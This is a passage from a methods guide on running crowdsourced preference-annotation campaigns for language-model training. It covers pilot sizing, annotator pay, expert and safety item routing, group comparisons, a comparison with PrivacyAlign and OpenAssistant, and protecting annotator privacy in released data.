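Small pilots reveal faults in the interface. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on whether AI agents reveal too much about the people they work for. They practised within the team, then ran three pilot studies with five annotators each. As a result, they simplified the instructions, put fewer items in each batch, required longer explanations and added warnings when an annotator's answers contradicted each other.

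Five people are too few to base a budget on, so a further pilot would have 50 people label 20 items each. It would take about 67 hours, including onboarding, and yield 1,000 judgments. That is enough to tell a 5 per cent skip rate from a 10 per cent one, unless a few people do most of the skipping. The pilot would also show how much working times vary, which matters for pay. *ComPO* (2024), on adapting language models to online communities, used a pilot to estimate that ten examples would take ten minutes, and set a fee for each batch of ten at an hourly rate of $15 or more. Annotators then took from 3 to 20 minutes. At $2.50 a batch, the fastest would earn $50 an hour and the slowest $7.50.

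The organisers can measure how consistent people are by showing each person some items twice. *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset on social dimensions of language, gave each participant 50 different examples and three repeats. Three repeats for each of 833 people would give about 2,500 repeated judgments, enough to estimate overall consistency to within about 2 points. These would take 125 hours.

The comparison of staffings depends on ρ, which the pilot is too small to measure. The organisers should estimate it after the first batch, from how much annotators differ in how often they choose the longer response. If ρ is much lower than 0.02, the organisers can raise the cap.

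### Changes for experts, safety and group comparisons

If 2,000 of the items need a lawyer or a pharmacist, the general pool should never see them. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published required annotators to flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and to rate them no further. This rule spares annotators from guessing, but the developer learns nothing about how to answer such requests.

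Specialist judgments cost much more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons for *JudgmentBench* from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks, about 51 per task. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on which organisation had supplied them, although many worked unpaid. At $125 an hour and 12 minutes a judgment, having two specialists judge each of the 2,000 items would cost $100,000, more than twice the pay for the whole open campaign. Double annotation is worth keeping here because a mistake about a dose is serious. The cap matters less on questions of fact. A skip should send the item to a specialist in another field.

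**Safety items** should go only to people who have agreed to read harmful material. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which studied opinions of harmful images, recruited only Prolific members who had opted in to such studies. The organisers should withdraw an item after two skips instead of three, so that fewer people see it, and set a daily limit as well as the total cap.

One or two judgments per item can't show how people disagree about harm. If 1,000 of the items concern safety and each needs ten judgments, those items will use 10,000 of the 50,000 judgments. The organisers could make room by dropping 3,000 ordinary items and collecting second judgments on only 4,000 of the rest. The safety results would reflect the views of people willing to read such material rather than those of the general public.

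Comparing groups requires many people in each. With two groups of 400 people and 60 judgments each, the margin of error on the difference between their average preferences is 1.3 percentage points. If one group makes up 5 per cent of the pool of 833, the margin rises to 3 points. In the pool of 50, that group would have two or three members, too few for any comparison.

Open access has to end once a group is full. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment to reach people the first had missed. Even so, the subsets they could balance on age, gender and ethnicity contain only 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators. People over 55 often needed help by video call, so 20 minutes of onboarding may not be enough for everyone.

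The organisers could also use 1,000 items instead of 40,000 and collect 25 judgments per item from each group, so that both groups judge the same material. The margin of error for comparing the groups on a single item would still be 28 points, so they would have to compare the groups by subject rather than item by item.

### Two campaigns with similar designs

PrivacyAlign and OpenAssistant each partly resemble the worked design. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which volunteers wrote prompts and replies and also ranked them.

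| | Worked design | PrivacyAlign | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Anyone, after an identity check | 599 people on Prolific | More than 13,500 volunteers |
| Work per person | At most 200 judgments | About 6 judgments | About 46 tasks on average, very unevenly spread |
| Judgments per item | 1 or 2 | At least 2 for training items and 3 for test items | 3 rankings |
| Declining | Free skipping | "Unsure", which the researchers reviewed and dropped | Skipping, which the guidelines advised for replies people could not verify |

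PrivacyAlign gave each person far fewer judgments. At six each, the 50,000-judgment campaign would need 8,333 people, and onboarding them would take longer than the judging. Tamber and colleagues kept their training short, with guidelines and one practice example.

Their annotators agreed on 78.1 per cent of preferences, with a kappa of 0.606. This agreement can't be attributed to the small workloads, because the researchers kept only pairs on which most of their AI judges had agreed which response was better, which removed the closest comparisons. After giving a first answer, annotators also saw an AI-written summary of each response and could change their minds, which may have moved them towards the same answer.

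OpenAssistant had no cap on how much one person could contribute, and a few enthusiasts produced a large part of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represents these contributors' values and interests. The website encouraged people to do more by awarding points and publishing leaderboards. It limited each person to eight unfinished tasks in any five minutes, but did not limit their total.

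The project's software also halted a conversation after more than 25 people had declined to write the next reply. That threshold is reasonable for a demanding writing task that volunteers often skip, but for comparisons it would expose far too many people to a distressing item.

Models the team trained with the rankings did not improve as consistently as InstructGPT had. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is because people ranked replies written by other people, not by the model. Neither project can therefore show whether combining the four choices produces a better reward model.

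### What to record and what to publish

Other researchers can check a campaign only if they know what its software did as well as what its annotators chose. The organisers should keep more than they release:

| Record | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Judgments, response positions and the models that wrote the responses | All of it, with a code for each annotator |
| Every offer, including skips and reasons | Skip counts for each item and subject |
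| Start and finish times | Time spent, without dates |
| Age, country, religion and similar answers | Broad categories, only where enough people share them |
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Nothing |
| Instructions, cap, test rules and exclusions | All of it, with the number of people each rule removed |

Annotator codes are essential because without them nobody can calculate ρ, hold out some people's judgments as a test, or correct for a minority who label much more than the others. But a code also links everything one person did. If the dataset lists 20 countries, five age bands, two genders and five religions, there are 1,000 combinations for 833 people, so many annotators would be the only person in theirs. A colleague who knows a certain woman took part could then find her row and read her opinions on politics or marriage.

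Skips can be even more revealing. A person who skips every prompt about abuse has told the organisers something she may never have told anyone else, so the table lists only totals.

Several precautions take little effort. The organisers can create new random codes for each release instead of publishing platform identifiers, which may be the same in every study a person joins. They can require at least ten people in any published combination of characteristics, and offer finer detail only to researchers who sign an agreement. They should keep identity-check records in a separate system and delete them once the last payment has cleared. Written explanations need a separate check because people mention their jobs and families. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told annotators not to include identifying information, but some people will forget such an instruction.

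Some annotators want credit for their work. *DialFork* let its 31 volunteers choose between a named acknowledgement and anonymity, and its data identifies them only by an opaque code. In a group that small, a public list of names makes it easier to match a person to a code. The consent form should explain this before people choose.

The categories also need documenting. *Whose View of Safety?* recruited its "East Asian" raters by selecting two of Prolific's options, "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern". Anyone who read only the label would misjudge whose opinions the data contains.
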